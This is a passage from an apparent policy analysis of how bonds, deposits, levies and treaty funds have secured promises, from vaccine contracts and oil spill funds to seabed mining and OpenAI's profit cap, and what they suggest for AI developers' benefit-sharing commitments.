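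Like India, the EU restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2021 it began requiring manufacturers to get permission before exporting them, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The EU exempted deliveries to poorer countries through COVAX, and by late March it had approved about 380 requests and refused only the Australian shipment. Export controls can therefore leave room for promises to poorer countries if the government includes the exemption from the start. India had also been generous, exporting to dozens of countries until infections surged at home.

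COVAX was weak partly because other buyers had ordered first. By November 2020, countries with 14% of the world's population had bought 51% of the first 7.5 billion doses in advance. Moderna did not agree to supply COVAX until May 2021, with 34 million doses due that year and up to 466 million in 2022. A firm can fully comply with such a contract and still deliver long after other buyers have received their doses.

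### The EU's case against AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca was also late in supplying the European Commission, which could afford to sue. The Commission had ordered 300 million doses and expected them by the end of June 2021, but AstraZeneca cut its forecast to 100 million after its Belgian supplier got much lower yields than planned. The Commission sued in Brussels in April, asking for 120 million doses by the end of June and a penalty of €10 per dose for each day of delay.

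The contract required AstraZeneca only to make its "best reasonable efforts", which gave it a real defence, since nobody had expected the yields to be so poor. But the judge found that the company should also have supplied the EU from the British factories named in the contract. AstraZeneca had kept their output for the United Kingdom, which had negotiated priority. On 18 June the judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses than it had supplied by the end of March, in three instalments ending on 27 September, or pay €10 for each missing dose.

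The penalty of €10 per missing dose was more than five times the price the EU was paying, which a Belgian minister had accidentally revealed to be about €1.78. But the order was a small financial threat overall. It covered 50 million doses, so the penalty could not exceed €500 million. By the day of the ruling, AstraZeneca had already delivered more than 70 million doses in total, and it needed only about 80 million by the end of September, so at most about €100 million was still at risk. Both sides declared victory, and in September they settled. AstraZeneca would deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, with rebates if it was late.

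The EU had a contract under Belgian law, a court in its own capital and many lawyers. It got a court order quickly, within two months of suing, but still waited up to nine extra months for two-thirds of the doses it had ordered. Countries waiting for COVAX had none of these advantages. A deposit with a neutral holder would have spared them a lawsuit, but someone would still have had to decide whether low yields excused the delay.

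### Novavax and Gavi's advance payment

Gavi's dispute with the American company Novavax was over an advance payment. In 2021 Gavi agreed to buy 350 million doses of Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine for COVAX and paid about $700 million upfront. In Williamson's terms, that payment was a hostage that the buyer had posted and the supplier held.

WHO did not approve Novavax's vaccine for emergency use until December 2021, when COVAX was about to have more vaccine than poorer countries could use. Gavi ordered only a small fraction of the 350 million doses in its contract with Novavax. In November 2022 Novavax cancelled the contract and kept the advance payment, saying Gavi had failed to order the doses. Gavi said it was owed a refund and went to arbitration in January 2023.

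Williamson warned that whoever holds a valuable hostage may find a reason to keep it, and Novavax's decision to keep Gavi's money can easily be read that way. Novavax could reply that it had spent the money preparing to make vaccine that Gavi no longer wanted. Both accounts fit the facts, and the parties settled in February 2024 before the arbitrators had to choose between them.

Novavax agreed to pay Gavi $75 million immediately and $80 million a year until 2028, a total of $475 million. It could make the yearly payments in vaccine if Gavi wanted any, and it offered up to $225 million more in vaccine credit. Excluding that credit, Gavi recovered about two-thirds of its $700 million. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used, the payments were worth a little under $400 million when the parties signed.

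Gavi had reason to worry that it might not get even that. A year earlier, Novavax had warned investors of substantial doubt that it could stay in business, and ordinary creditors of a bankrupt drug company may recover very little. The settlement therefore gave Gavi a security interest in money the Serum Institute was due to pay Novavax for a malaria vaccine ingredient, so Gavi would have first claim on that money if Novavax failed. Gavi got this protection, which covered a refund rather than vaccines, only after the first deal had collapsed.

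### What the G7 governments gave

In June 2021 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, promised to give 870 million vaccine doses directly over the following year and aimed to deliver at least half by the end of 2021.

In October 2021 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that rich countries had delivered 261 million of the 1.8 billion doses they had promised, or 14%. Four manufacturers or partnerships (AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech) had delivered 120 million of the 994 million doses they had allocated to COVAX, or 12%. On those figures, manufacturers with contracts did no better than governments that had made public pledges. But many of the promised and allocated doses were not due until 2022, so neither percentage shows how many commitments were broken.

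The governments caught up later. In June 2022 the G7 countries reported that they had provided nearly 1.2 billion doses since the earlier summit, more than they had promised. The United States alone had shipped 400 million by the end of January 2022. But many of the doses were of little use by then. UNICEF reported that poorer countries had refused more than 100 million in December 2021 alone, mainly because the doses were about to expire.

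This is close to what happened in 2009. Governments kept most of their promises once their own people had enough vaccine, but neither pledge put anything at stake if the doses came late. A recipient that counted only the final total would rate these governments as reliable. For a poorer country that needed the doses in the spring of 2021, the delay caused most of the harm.

### Unwilling, unable or not allowed

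The failures look different when sorted by cause.

| Promise | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| CSL to the United States, 2009 | Australia took the first doses | Not allowed |
| United States to WHO, 2009 | Postponed its donation during shortages at home | Unwilling |
| Serum Institute to COVAX, 2021 | No shipments for eight months | Not allowed |
| AstraZeneca to the EU, 2021 | Two-thirds of the doses late | Unable, and partly unwilling |
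| Novavax to COVAX, 2021 | Vaccine approved too late to be wanted | Unable |
| G7 governments, 2021 | Many doses late and close to expiry | Unwilling |

The labels are rough. In 2009 the American government was short of vaccine, but it had some doses and chose to give them to Americans first. Yields were low at several factories, so CSL might have delivered the American order late anyway. "Unwilling" also covers a health minister who puts dying patients at home first, and few voters would blame the minister for that.

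The government failures in the table were caused by choices about priorities, while the firms' failures were caused mostly by production problems or by their own governments. A bond would have helped with only some of these failures. A large one might have led AstraZeneca to supply the EU from its British factories sooner, but it would have had to outweigh whatever the company owed the United Kingdom for breaking its UK contract. A bond could not have sped up Novavax's vaccine, but it would have given Gavi its money back without arbitration.

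These cases cannot show that firms are more reliable than states, and not only because there are few of them. COVAX was buying most of its doses from manufacturers under contract, whereas governments had announced donations, and sales tend to be delivered more punctually than gifts. The failures were also linked, because India's ban held back the Serum Institute's deliveries, and many of the doses the G7 donated came from the same manufacturers that were slow to supply COVAX. The 2009 virus turned out to be mild and COVID-19 did not, so a difference between promises made in the two pandemics may reflect the emergency rather than who made the promise. No firm or government in these cases had posted a deposit in advance, so the records cannot show what collateral would have added.

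India's export ban is the hardest case for any kind of collateral. A bond from Serum would have paid COVAX some money in April 2021, when there was almost no vaccine for sale at any price. To prevent the ban, a deposit from the Indian government would have had to outweigh the deaths of its own citizens, and no government would have posted one that large. COVAX would have lost much less if it had bought from factories in several countries, but rich buyers had already reserved most of what those factories could make.

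## Experiments and field studies of firms that must post bonds

The evidence on how deposits work comes from outside the pandemic record. Researchers have tested deposits in the laboratory, where they can add a deposit and change nothing else. American regulators also require oil and coal companies to post bonds to guarantee cleanup, and some of those bonds have worked much better than others.

### Deposits in the laboratory

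*Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested a game-theoretic model of hostage posting in several experiments. The results were consistent with players who anticipate what the other side will do once the hostage is posted and who guard against the worst outcome. A developer that guards against the worst outcome might refuse to post a bond it could lose because of an export ban, even if posting it would be profitable on average.

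*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) has the clearest numbers. Its 288 subjects, mostly students in London and Exeter, played for real money. An investor could keep 2 points or invest them. Investing turned them into 8 points, which another player, the allocator, could split evenly or keep. After five rounds, most groups played ten more in which allocators could first put points in escrow, which they would lose if they kept all the proceeds.

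An allocator earned 4 more points by keeping all 8 than by splitting them. A deposit of 6 was therefore enough to make splitting more profitable, but a deposit of 3 was not. A forfeited deposit went to no one, so it could deter the allocator but not compensate the investor.

| Deposit | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split | Games with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | 40% | 41% | 16% |
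| 3 points, the most allowed | 59% | 39% | 23% |
| 3 points, when 6 was allowed | 23% | 38% | 9% |
| 6 points, chosen by the allocator | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| 6 points, imposed by the computer | 100% | 95% | 95% |

Allocators who could post a deposit of 6 points did so 76% of the time. Of all the games in that group, including those where they posted less, 70% ended with an investment and an even split, compared with 16% of games where no deposit was possible.

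The small deposit was worse than no deposit, because investors trusted it even though the allocators who posted it were no more honest than those who posted none. Investors who relied on it gave up 2 points and got back 1.6 on average. When allocators could post at most 3 points, the share who split fell from about half to zero over the ten rounds.

In the AI example, the developer needed a bond of at least $5 billion for delivering to be more profitable than defaulting. The 3-point deposit corresponds to a bond of $3.75 billion. If developers behaved like these allocators, that bond would persuade more of the poorer countries to accept the limits but would not make developers any more likely to deliver.

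Investors were much warier of a 3-point deposit when they knew the allocator could have posted 6. Recipients could therefore name a sufficient sum at the start of negotiations, so that a developer offering less has to explain why. Allocators who posted 3 points when they could have posted 6 were about as honest as the others, but this comparison is weak because only eight investors trusted them.

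Where the deposit goes also matters. Servátka and colleagues let the trusted player give an entire starting sum to the other player before the game began, and most did. The other player then sent more money, but not enough to make up for the gift, and the trusted player returned no more than before. Shares that a developer handed over on signing would probably have the same weakness.

A hostage can also be exposure to punishment. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017), in *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Players could choose how severely the other could punish them, either all at once or in small steps that depended on the other's steps. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. The gradual version resembles the yearly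 instalments that Gerber and Wichardt proposed for treaty deposits.

### Offered or demanded

Recipients of AI benefits may have to insist on collateral, but Bracht and Feltovich found that allocators shared almost as often when a large deposit was imposed on them. They split the proceeds 95% of the time when the computer imposed the deposit, compared with 97% when they chose it themselves.

*Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) found that people thought better of a company's intentions when it volunteered for inspections and a penalty than when it agreed to them under pressure. In the first experiment, 198 Japanese students read about an instrument maker that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. The company then accepted outside inspections and promised to close its factory if the inspectors caught management in any deception.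 Half the students read that the company had offered this itself, and half that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it. On a five-point scale of good intentions, the company scored 3.8 when it had volunteered and 2.8 when it had not.

In a second experiment, 313 students read about a fast food chain that had used chicken from a country with bird flu, and some of them read about no hostage. Trust in the chain's intentions recovered almost completely when it had volunteered for inspections, but stayed about as low as in the no-hostage group when it had given in to demands for them. Students in both hostage groups were equally willing to eat there again, and more willing than those who had read about no hostage.

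In the third experiment, each of 44 students could send up to 500 yen to a partner, who was secretly one of the experimenters. The partner would triple the money in another room, then either come back to share it or leave with all of it. Before going, the partner left behind a wallet and phone worth more than the money at stake. For some students, the partner volunteered to leave them, and for others, the experimenter told the partner to. Students in the two groups sent about the same amount. In a second game, without the wallet and phone, students sent more than before to partners who had volunteered them and less than before to partners who had been told to leave them.

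So an imposed bond seems to work while it is in place but to earn the firm little goodwill afterwards. That would suit recipients who want $10 billion of services and don't need to think well of the supplier. It would be a problem if an agreement returned the bond halfway through and relied on goodwill for the remaining years. But Nakayachi and Watabe measured only how much people trusted whoever posted the bond. The companies were fictional and the partner was an actor, so the experiments can't show that bonds make anyone more honest.

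### Texas makes its drillers buy cover

An oil company that has finished with a well must plug it, usually with cement, to stop oil, gas and salt water from leaking. Plugging earns the company nothing, and a small company can sometimes avoid it by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring operators to buy private cover, typically a bond from an insurer, for damage that their own assets could not pay for. If the operator fails to clean up, the insurer pays the state and then tries to recover the money from the operator.

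*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the state's records to study the law's effects. Firms had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, so the law reached them in different months, and Boomhower could track what happened as it did. Boomhower also compared large and small firms. A large firm already had plenty to lose from a spill, so the law should have made little difference to it. Small firms should have adjusted most if they had been risking damage they could not afford to pay for, as the American Economic Association explains in its summary of the study.

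Small firms produced less, some left the business, and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have been greater than its value.

This is much better evidence than a laboratory game, because companies had real money at stake and the law required good and bad operators alike to have cover. But part of the improvement came from safer operators replacing risky ones. That is fine for a state that wants clean groundwater regardless of who pumps the oil. Poorer countries that have a contract with a particular developer gain less if the bond requirement drives that developer out of the market.

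The Texas bonds were also fairly small, which seems to conflict with what Bracht and Feltovich found. The difference is probably that an insurer backed them. According to the American Economic Association, insurers base a driller's premium on its ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. Suppose, using invented prices, that a careful driller can get a $25,000 bond for $500 a year, while one with many violations must give the insurer the full $25,000 as security for the same bond or go without. The second driller may not be able to stay in business. In the laboratory, a 3-point deposit was equally easy for everyone to post, so most allocators posted it and investors learned nothing from it.

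### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

A 1977 US federal law requires a coal company to post a bond before it opens a surface mine. The bond must be large enough to pay for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. States could let financially strong companies *self-bond*, which meant promising to pay for the clean-up themselves, without an outside guarantor. A company had to pass a test based on its accounts or credit rating, and its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its net worth.

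A self-bond is a company's unsecured promise to pay, so it loses its value just when the regulator needs it. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest coal producers, together had more than $2 billion of clean-up costs covered by self-bonds when they filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016.

Wyoming acted before Alpha went bankrupt but still could not get replacement security in time. In May 2015 it told Alpha that the company no longer qualified for its existing kind of bond and had 90 days to provide another. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, within that period. The state settled for a priority claim of $61 million against about $411 million of clean-up obligations, or about 15%. It could have tried to shut the mines instead, but the mines provided wages and were the most likely source of money for the clean-up.

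The companies reorganised and kept mining, and they or the buyers of their mines largely replaced the self-bonds with guarantees from outside firms. But the public was lucky that the mines were worth running. An AI contract that required a bond only once the developer's finances weakened would have the same flaw, because by then no bank would provide one cheaply and the recipients would not want to push their supplier into bankruptcy.

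### Bonds that don't cover the wells

An outside guarantor is not enough if the bond is too small. Texas has long let an operator cover all its wells with a single bond, whose size depends on how many wells it has. If plugging a well costs $30,000, which is a round figure for illustration, the bonds compare with the clean-up bill like this:

| Wells | Bond | Cost of plugging them all | Share covered |
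|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25,000 | $300,000 | 8% |
| 99 | $50,000 | $3 million | 2% |
| 100 | $250,000 | $3 million | 8% |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $30 million | 0.8% |

An operator with 100 wells can buy 900 more without increasing its bond. Boomhower's results suggest that these bonds could still screen out some of the worst small operators, but the bonds leave the state with most of the bill when a company fails. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one pandemic year, leaving a wave of abandoned wells. Virginia Palacios, who runs the watchdog group Commission Shift, told the magazine that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them.

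Large firms can fail too. DeSmog's *As Fracking Companies Face Bankruptcy, US Regulators Enable Firms to Duck Cleanup* (2019) cites EP Energy, one of the largest producers in the Eagle Ford Shale of Texas, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2019. Once a company files for bankruptcy, the regulator can do little. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," says Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026).

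The minimum bond for a single lease on federal land stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when a federal rule raised it to $150,000. Consumer prices rose about tenfold over that period. Companies had an incentive to keep the old figure, and no regulator had to justify it each year.

A fixed bond behind an AI promise could become too small much faster. Suppose the developer had promised a fifth of its computing capacity instead of $10 billion of services, and that fifth was worth $50 billion in year five. With a 30% chance of paying full damages and $2 billion of reputation at stake, as before, the developer would need a bond of $33 billion to make delivery worthwhile. The original $5 billion bond would be at least as inadequate as the 3-point deposit. An agreement could avoid this by requiring the developer to top up the bond as its capacity grows, and by counting a missed top-up as a default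 while the developer can still pay.

### Students, drillers and AI developers

The laboratory results apply best to a rich developer that could deliver but would rather not. They suggest that a deposit larger than the gain from cheating works very well, and that people post it willingly when it gets them a deal. But the students in these games decided within minutes, for a few pounds. The computer recorded exactly whether an allocator had split the money, whereas the parties to an AI contract could argue for years over whether the developer had supplied the models it promised. The games also left out the risk that a government forbids the developer to deliver.

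The Texas study is more relevant to developers that might run out of money. The effects it found were concentrated among small firms, and the leading AI developers are not small. A start-up that has borrowed heavily to buy chips is a closer match, since it could promise billions in services and fail before they fall due. Texas insurers could also use a long history of wells and spills to set their premiums. No comparable record exists for AI benefit-sharing, so an insurer would have to guess, or demand so much security that the developer might as well post the cash itself.

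Texas could also stop a company without a bond from operating. The poorer countries in the example have no such power over a developer abroad. The developer's home state does, and could make a bond a condition of doing business, but the bond would then depend on the home state continuing to require it.

None of these studies compares a firm's bond with a government's. Bracht and Feltovich mention that the allocator in their game could stand for a government tempted to expropriate a foreign investor. The arithmetic of the deposit would be the same, but no one has tested whether a government would respond to it as students do. There is also no field evidence for governments like that from Texas, because no regulator can order a state to post a bond before it makes a promise.

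## Treaties under which companies pay or give up assets directly

Texas could make its drillers post bonds because it licenses them. No international body licenses AI developers, but under several treaties companies give money or property to an international fund or authority. Treaties on oil spills, seabed mining, seeds and genetic data work this way, and payment has ranged from almost full to almost none.

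| Subject | Who owes | What they hand over | If they default | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spills | Tanker owners, and companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year | Owners buy insurance; receivers pay a levy per tonne | Victims claim on the insurer; receivers owe interest and their government must act | Over 99% of about £745 million in levies |
| Seabed mining | Applicants for a mine site | A second site of equal value | They get no contract | Sites and survey data, but no royalties |
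| Seeds | Companies that sign a standard contract to get samples | A share of sales of some new varieties | Arbitration | Very little; the first compulsory payment came in 2018 |
| Genetic data (Cali Fund) | Nobody, though large users "should" pay | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Nothing | $10,588 |

### Oil spills

The *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2020) requires a tanker's owner to pay for spill damage whether or not the owner was at fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. Owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and the treaty includes a model certificate to prove it. Member states must check that ships using their ports have this cover, even ships that fly the flag of a country outside the treaty.

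Victims can claim directly from the insurer. Many tankers belong to companies that own only one ship, so after a wreck the owner may have nothing left for a court to take. The insurer cannot use the owner's bankruptcy or breach of the policy as a reason not to pay, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill on purpose. This kind of cover is a bond and was one of Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof parties.

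Victims whose losses exceed the owner's limit can claim from the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which are funded by companies that receive oil by sea. If a tanker of 20,000 gross tons caused £100 million of damage, the insurer would pay the owner's limit of about £14 million, and the main fund, the 1992 Fund, would pay the other £86 million. The companies that owe the levy receive about 1.45 billion tonnes of oil a year, so they would pay about 6 pence per tonne. A refiner that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £600,000. The insurer and the 1992 Fund together can pay up to about £208 million for one spill.

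The fund invoices the companies directly, and a state has to pay only if it has volunteered to (IOPC Funds, 2025). The levies due in March 2026 came to about 2.4 pence per tonne.

Almost every company pays its contributions to the 1992 Fund. On 1 October 2025, £3.1 million was outstanding, or 0.42% of everything the fund had levied since 1996, according to the IOPC Funds' *Rapport sur les contributions* (2025). Two companies owed about three-quarters of it. One, in Venezuela, owed £1 million, and the fund had spent years trying to discuss the debt with the authorities there. The other, in Iran, owed £1.4 million and had tried to pay in May 2023, but banking sanctions stopped the transfer. Its position, willing and able to pay but not allowed to, was much like Anthropic's in June 2026.

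The levy is an unsecured promise, and the fund recovers little when a company fails. It claimed £86,000 from a bankrupt British company in the Petroplus refining group and had recovered about £9,000 by 2022. Five bankrupt companies together owed it £152,000. The fund can absorb these losses by charging the other contributors slightly more, which a recipient relying on one AI developer could not do.

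A government must report each year which companies received oil and how much, and it must use its own law to make sure they pay, but it does not have to pay their debts itself. According to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026), if the reports or a company's payments are two or more years late, the fund assesses that government's own claims after a spill but delays paying them until the government fixes the problem. This applied to 15 states in February 2026. Private victims in those countries, such as fishermen, can still be paid. At a meeting in November 2025, one delegation objected that the conventions gave no basis for the penalty, but most governments supported extending the rules to cover financial losses caused by missing reports (IOPC Funds, 2025).

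States have a worse record than companies in this system. At the end of 2025, 30 of the roughly 120 member states were missing reports, and the Dominican Republic's gaps went back to 1999, according to the IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). The fund cannot invoice a company it does not know about. In March 2025 it began sending six countries bills based on estimates. Panama then filed its reports, but the other five did not, and their bills for £770,000 remained unpaid.

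Most governments cooperate partly because they benefit. A country that imports oil by sea also has a coast that a tanker could pollute, so the levy protects its own citizens. The home state in the AI example would have little such stake in delivering the services.

The fund's membership is also a problem. The United States is outside the fund and has its own compensation scheme, while China applies the fund's convention only in Hong Kong (IOPC Funds, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026). So the two countries with most of the leading AI developers have largely stayed out of the fund, even though it works well and costs companies very little.

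Governments have also been slow to copy the scheme. In 1996 they agreed a similar treaty for chemicals and other hazardous cargo, which requires shipowners to carry insurance and cargo receivers to pay into a fund. MarineLink's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026) reports that the treaty will take effect in November 2027, 31 years after it was agreed.

### Reserved mine sites on the seabed

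The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains the nearest precedent for collateral in kind. It treats minerals beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. The main commercial interest is in nodules, lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

Under the convention's basic rules, a company that wants to explore for nodules must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the Authority its survey data on both. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. The company gets a contract for the other part.

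Letting the Authority choose gives the company a reason to divide the area fairly. If the company drew one site worth $600 million and another worth $400 million, it would expect to lose the $600 million site. The parties therefore do not need to agree on what either site is worth, as they would with "$10 billion" of AI services. But the company knows more about the seabed than the Authority because it did the surveying.

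A reserved site is closer to an advance payment than to collateral. The company gives up the site before it gets a contract, so the Authority does not have to trust the company to deliver it later. But the site is then gone for good, like shares that a developer hands over on signing, so it does not secure the company's other promises. If the company later refused to pay royalties, the Authority would have to threaten its contract.

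The site is also of little use to a recipient that cannot mine it. The convention originally required contractors to make their mining technology available to the Enterprise on fair terms. Industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that duty before anyone had started commercial mining. The Enterprise has never mined anything, and developing countries that wanted to use reserved sites needed foreign partners. Nauru and Tonga, for example, sponsor subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company to explore reserved sites in the Pacific.

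Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that the company turned to the United States in early 2025, while talks on the Authority's mining rules were stalled. The United States never joined the convention and claims the right to license its citizens to mine the seabed in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* (2026) explains that a 1980 law puts the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in charge of these licences. That law does not require applicants to offer a second site to anyone.

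The company's American subsidiary has applied for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The application covers about 65,000 square kilometres, up from about 25,000 in its first application in April 2025, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. NOAA found the application complete in April 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 13 October. In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

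In May, NOAA also certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only let the agency begin its environmental review, though Investing News Network's headline called it approval of a licence. On 30 September, two conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application, arguing that the agency had not shown the public the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

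A company that mined under an American permit could have trouble selling the metal in Europe or Japan, because members of the convention must not recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules. But American buyers could still buy the metal, and the Authority would get neither a site nor a royalty from the permit.

### Seeds

Under the 2001 International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty), countries share seed samples of 64 crops. A company that wants a sample must sign a standard contract. If it uses the sample to breed a new variety and then stops others from breeding with that variety, usually by patenting it, it owes 0.77% of the variety's sales to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization can take a company that does not pay to arbitration.

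The contract is binding, but it has raised very little money. Governments adopted it in 2006, and the first compulsory payment came only in 2018, when the vegetable breeder Nunhems paid about $119,000. Most of the money that the fund has distributed came from voluntary government contributions rather than from companies bound by the contract.

Companies can avoid paying without breaking the contract. A new variety can take more than ten years to breed, so any payment is years away. A breeder can also use seed from its own collection, or protect the variety with plant breeders' rights, which leave others free to breed with it and make payment voluntary. A company that sells $100 million of a patented variety owes $770,000, but it would owe nothing on the same sales under breeders' rights.

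In 2013 governments began work on a reform to increase these payments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025*, 2025). The main idea was a subscription under which companies would pay a small percentage of all their seed sales, regardless of which samples they had used. The reform failed at a meeting in Lima in November 2025, after 12 years of talks and 14 meetings of its working group (IISD, *No Consensus on Measures to Enhance ITPGRFA's Multilateral System*). The treaty's governing body decides by consensus, so countries did not vote on the reform.

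On the last day, the chair proposed that countries adopt the revised contract immediately and leave the payment rates and thresholds to their next session, according to Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end*. Developing countries from Latin America, Africa, the Near East and Asia rejected this, according to *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), written for the Third World Network, which shares their criticisms. The proposal would have committed them to new terms for sharing seeds before they knew the payment rates. Down To Earth expected further meetings before the next session, but in Seed World's *She's in a League of Her Own*, a seed-sector representative called the outcome "a full stop" and said there was no formal plan to continue.

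### The Cali Fund

Companies can also develop drugs, cosmetics or crops from gene sequences they download from public databases, without handling a seed or any other sample. Governments created the Cali Fund at a UN biodiversity summit in 2024 to collect a share of the proceeds, and it opened in February 2025. At least half of its money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

Contributions to the fund depend on a company's sector and size, so no one has to trace which sequence went into which product. A company in a sector that uses genetic data should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit (Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*). The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit could choose to pay $50 million instead of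 $100 million.

But payment is voluntary. By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies, against a hoped-for $1 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). No large drug, farming or biotechnology company had paid. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* cites an estimate from The Guardian that the 15 largest drug companies would have owed about $756 million on their 2025 results, less than 0.5% of their profits.

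In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI says that a company that pays into the fund puts itself at a small disadvantage against rivals that do not. Pakhi Das of the nonprofit Plant-for-the-Planet adds that no country has passed, or is even discussing, a law to encourage contributions. Companies also want proof that national authorities will accept a payment to the fund, so that they do not pay twice for the same data. That concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why almost nobody has paid even a small amount. Companies can download the same data from the same free databases without paying.

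Poorer countries might not get much of the money even if companies paid. Makowska Curran (2026) calculated that a formula giving priority to the geographic origin of genetic data would send nearly half of the money to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states. At their October 2026 summit in Armenia, governments postponed until 2028 decisions on who should pay and how to divide the money.

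### Why oil companies pay

The oil levy works even though receivers do not have to insure their payments or post a deposit. Insurance matters for shipowners because their bills are rare and large and may fall on a company with no other assets. An AI developer that might go bankrupt before year five is in a similar position to those shipowners.

Compulsion explains more of the difference between the schemes, but seed companies also sign binding contracts. A seed company can arrange its business so that it owes nothing, while a refiner that relies on imported crude has to bring it in through a port or terminal, where officials can measure it. The Cali Fund's formula would be almost as hard to avoid because it uses a company's total profit or revenue, but no government requires companies to pay. Of the three schemes, only the oil levy is both legally required and hard to avoid.

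An international body that controls something companies need can rely less on courts. Seabed applicants give up a site because the Authority will not give them a contract otherwise, and flu vaccine makers have a similar reason to keep paying WHO. This works only while companies cannot get the same thing elsewhere. The Metals Company found another government willing to consider a permit, and users of genetic data never needed permission.

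The oil levy is also very cheap. A tonne of crude costs several hundred pounds, so few companies would risk a dispute with their own government over 2.4 pence. Even for the 2002 *Prestige* spill off Spain, the largest single levy was 5.5 pence per tonne. The fund's record is good evidence that companies will pay small, regular charges that their competitors also pay, but much weaker evidence that one developer would hand over $10 billion.

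Member states charge the levy to the refiner that receives the oil, not the foreign company that pumped it. Rich countries in an AI agreement could raise money in a similar way, by charging a levy on the AI services that large businesses in their territory buy, even if the developer refused to sign. If those businesses spent $200 billion a year on AI (an invented figure), a 1% levy would raise $10 billion in five years. The developer's home state could not block the payments directly, though an export ban would reduce them. But poorer countries would receive cash instead of AI services, and would rely on the rich countries' governments to keep collecting it.

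## How AI developers have kept their own public commitments

No government requires AI developers to share their profits, so their record consists of voluntary promises. The closest of these to benefit-sharing was OpenAI's profit cap. In 2019, OpenAI promised to limit what its investors could earn and to give a nonprofit everything above the limit. It dropped the limit in 2025, when it was still losing money and had no excess profits to hand over.

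### What the profit cap promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a subsidiary that the nonprofit would control and that could take outside investment. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap returns for investors and employees, with first-round investors limited to 100 times what they had put in.

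An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The promise was looser than the 100-fold figure suggests. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and said only that it expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not in the first round (Fortune, 2019), so the 100-fold figure did not describe its terms. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected the public evidence, *The Economist* and The Information later reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 600-fold within ten years.

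The 2019 announcement also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". To guard against self-dealing, it let only board members without a financial stake vote on payouts to investors. But that safeguard depended on the board, and the announcement gave outsiders no way to enforce the cap.

### What replaced it

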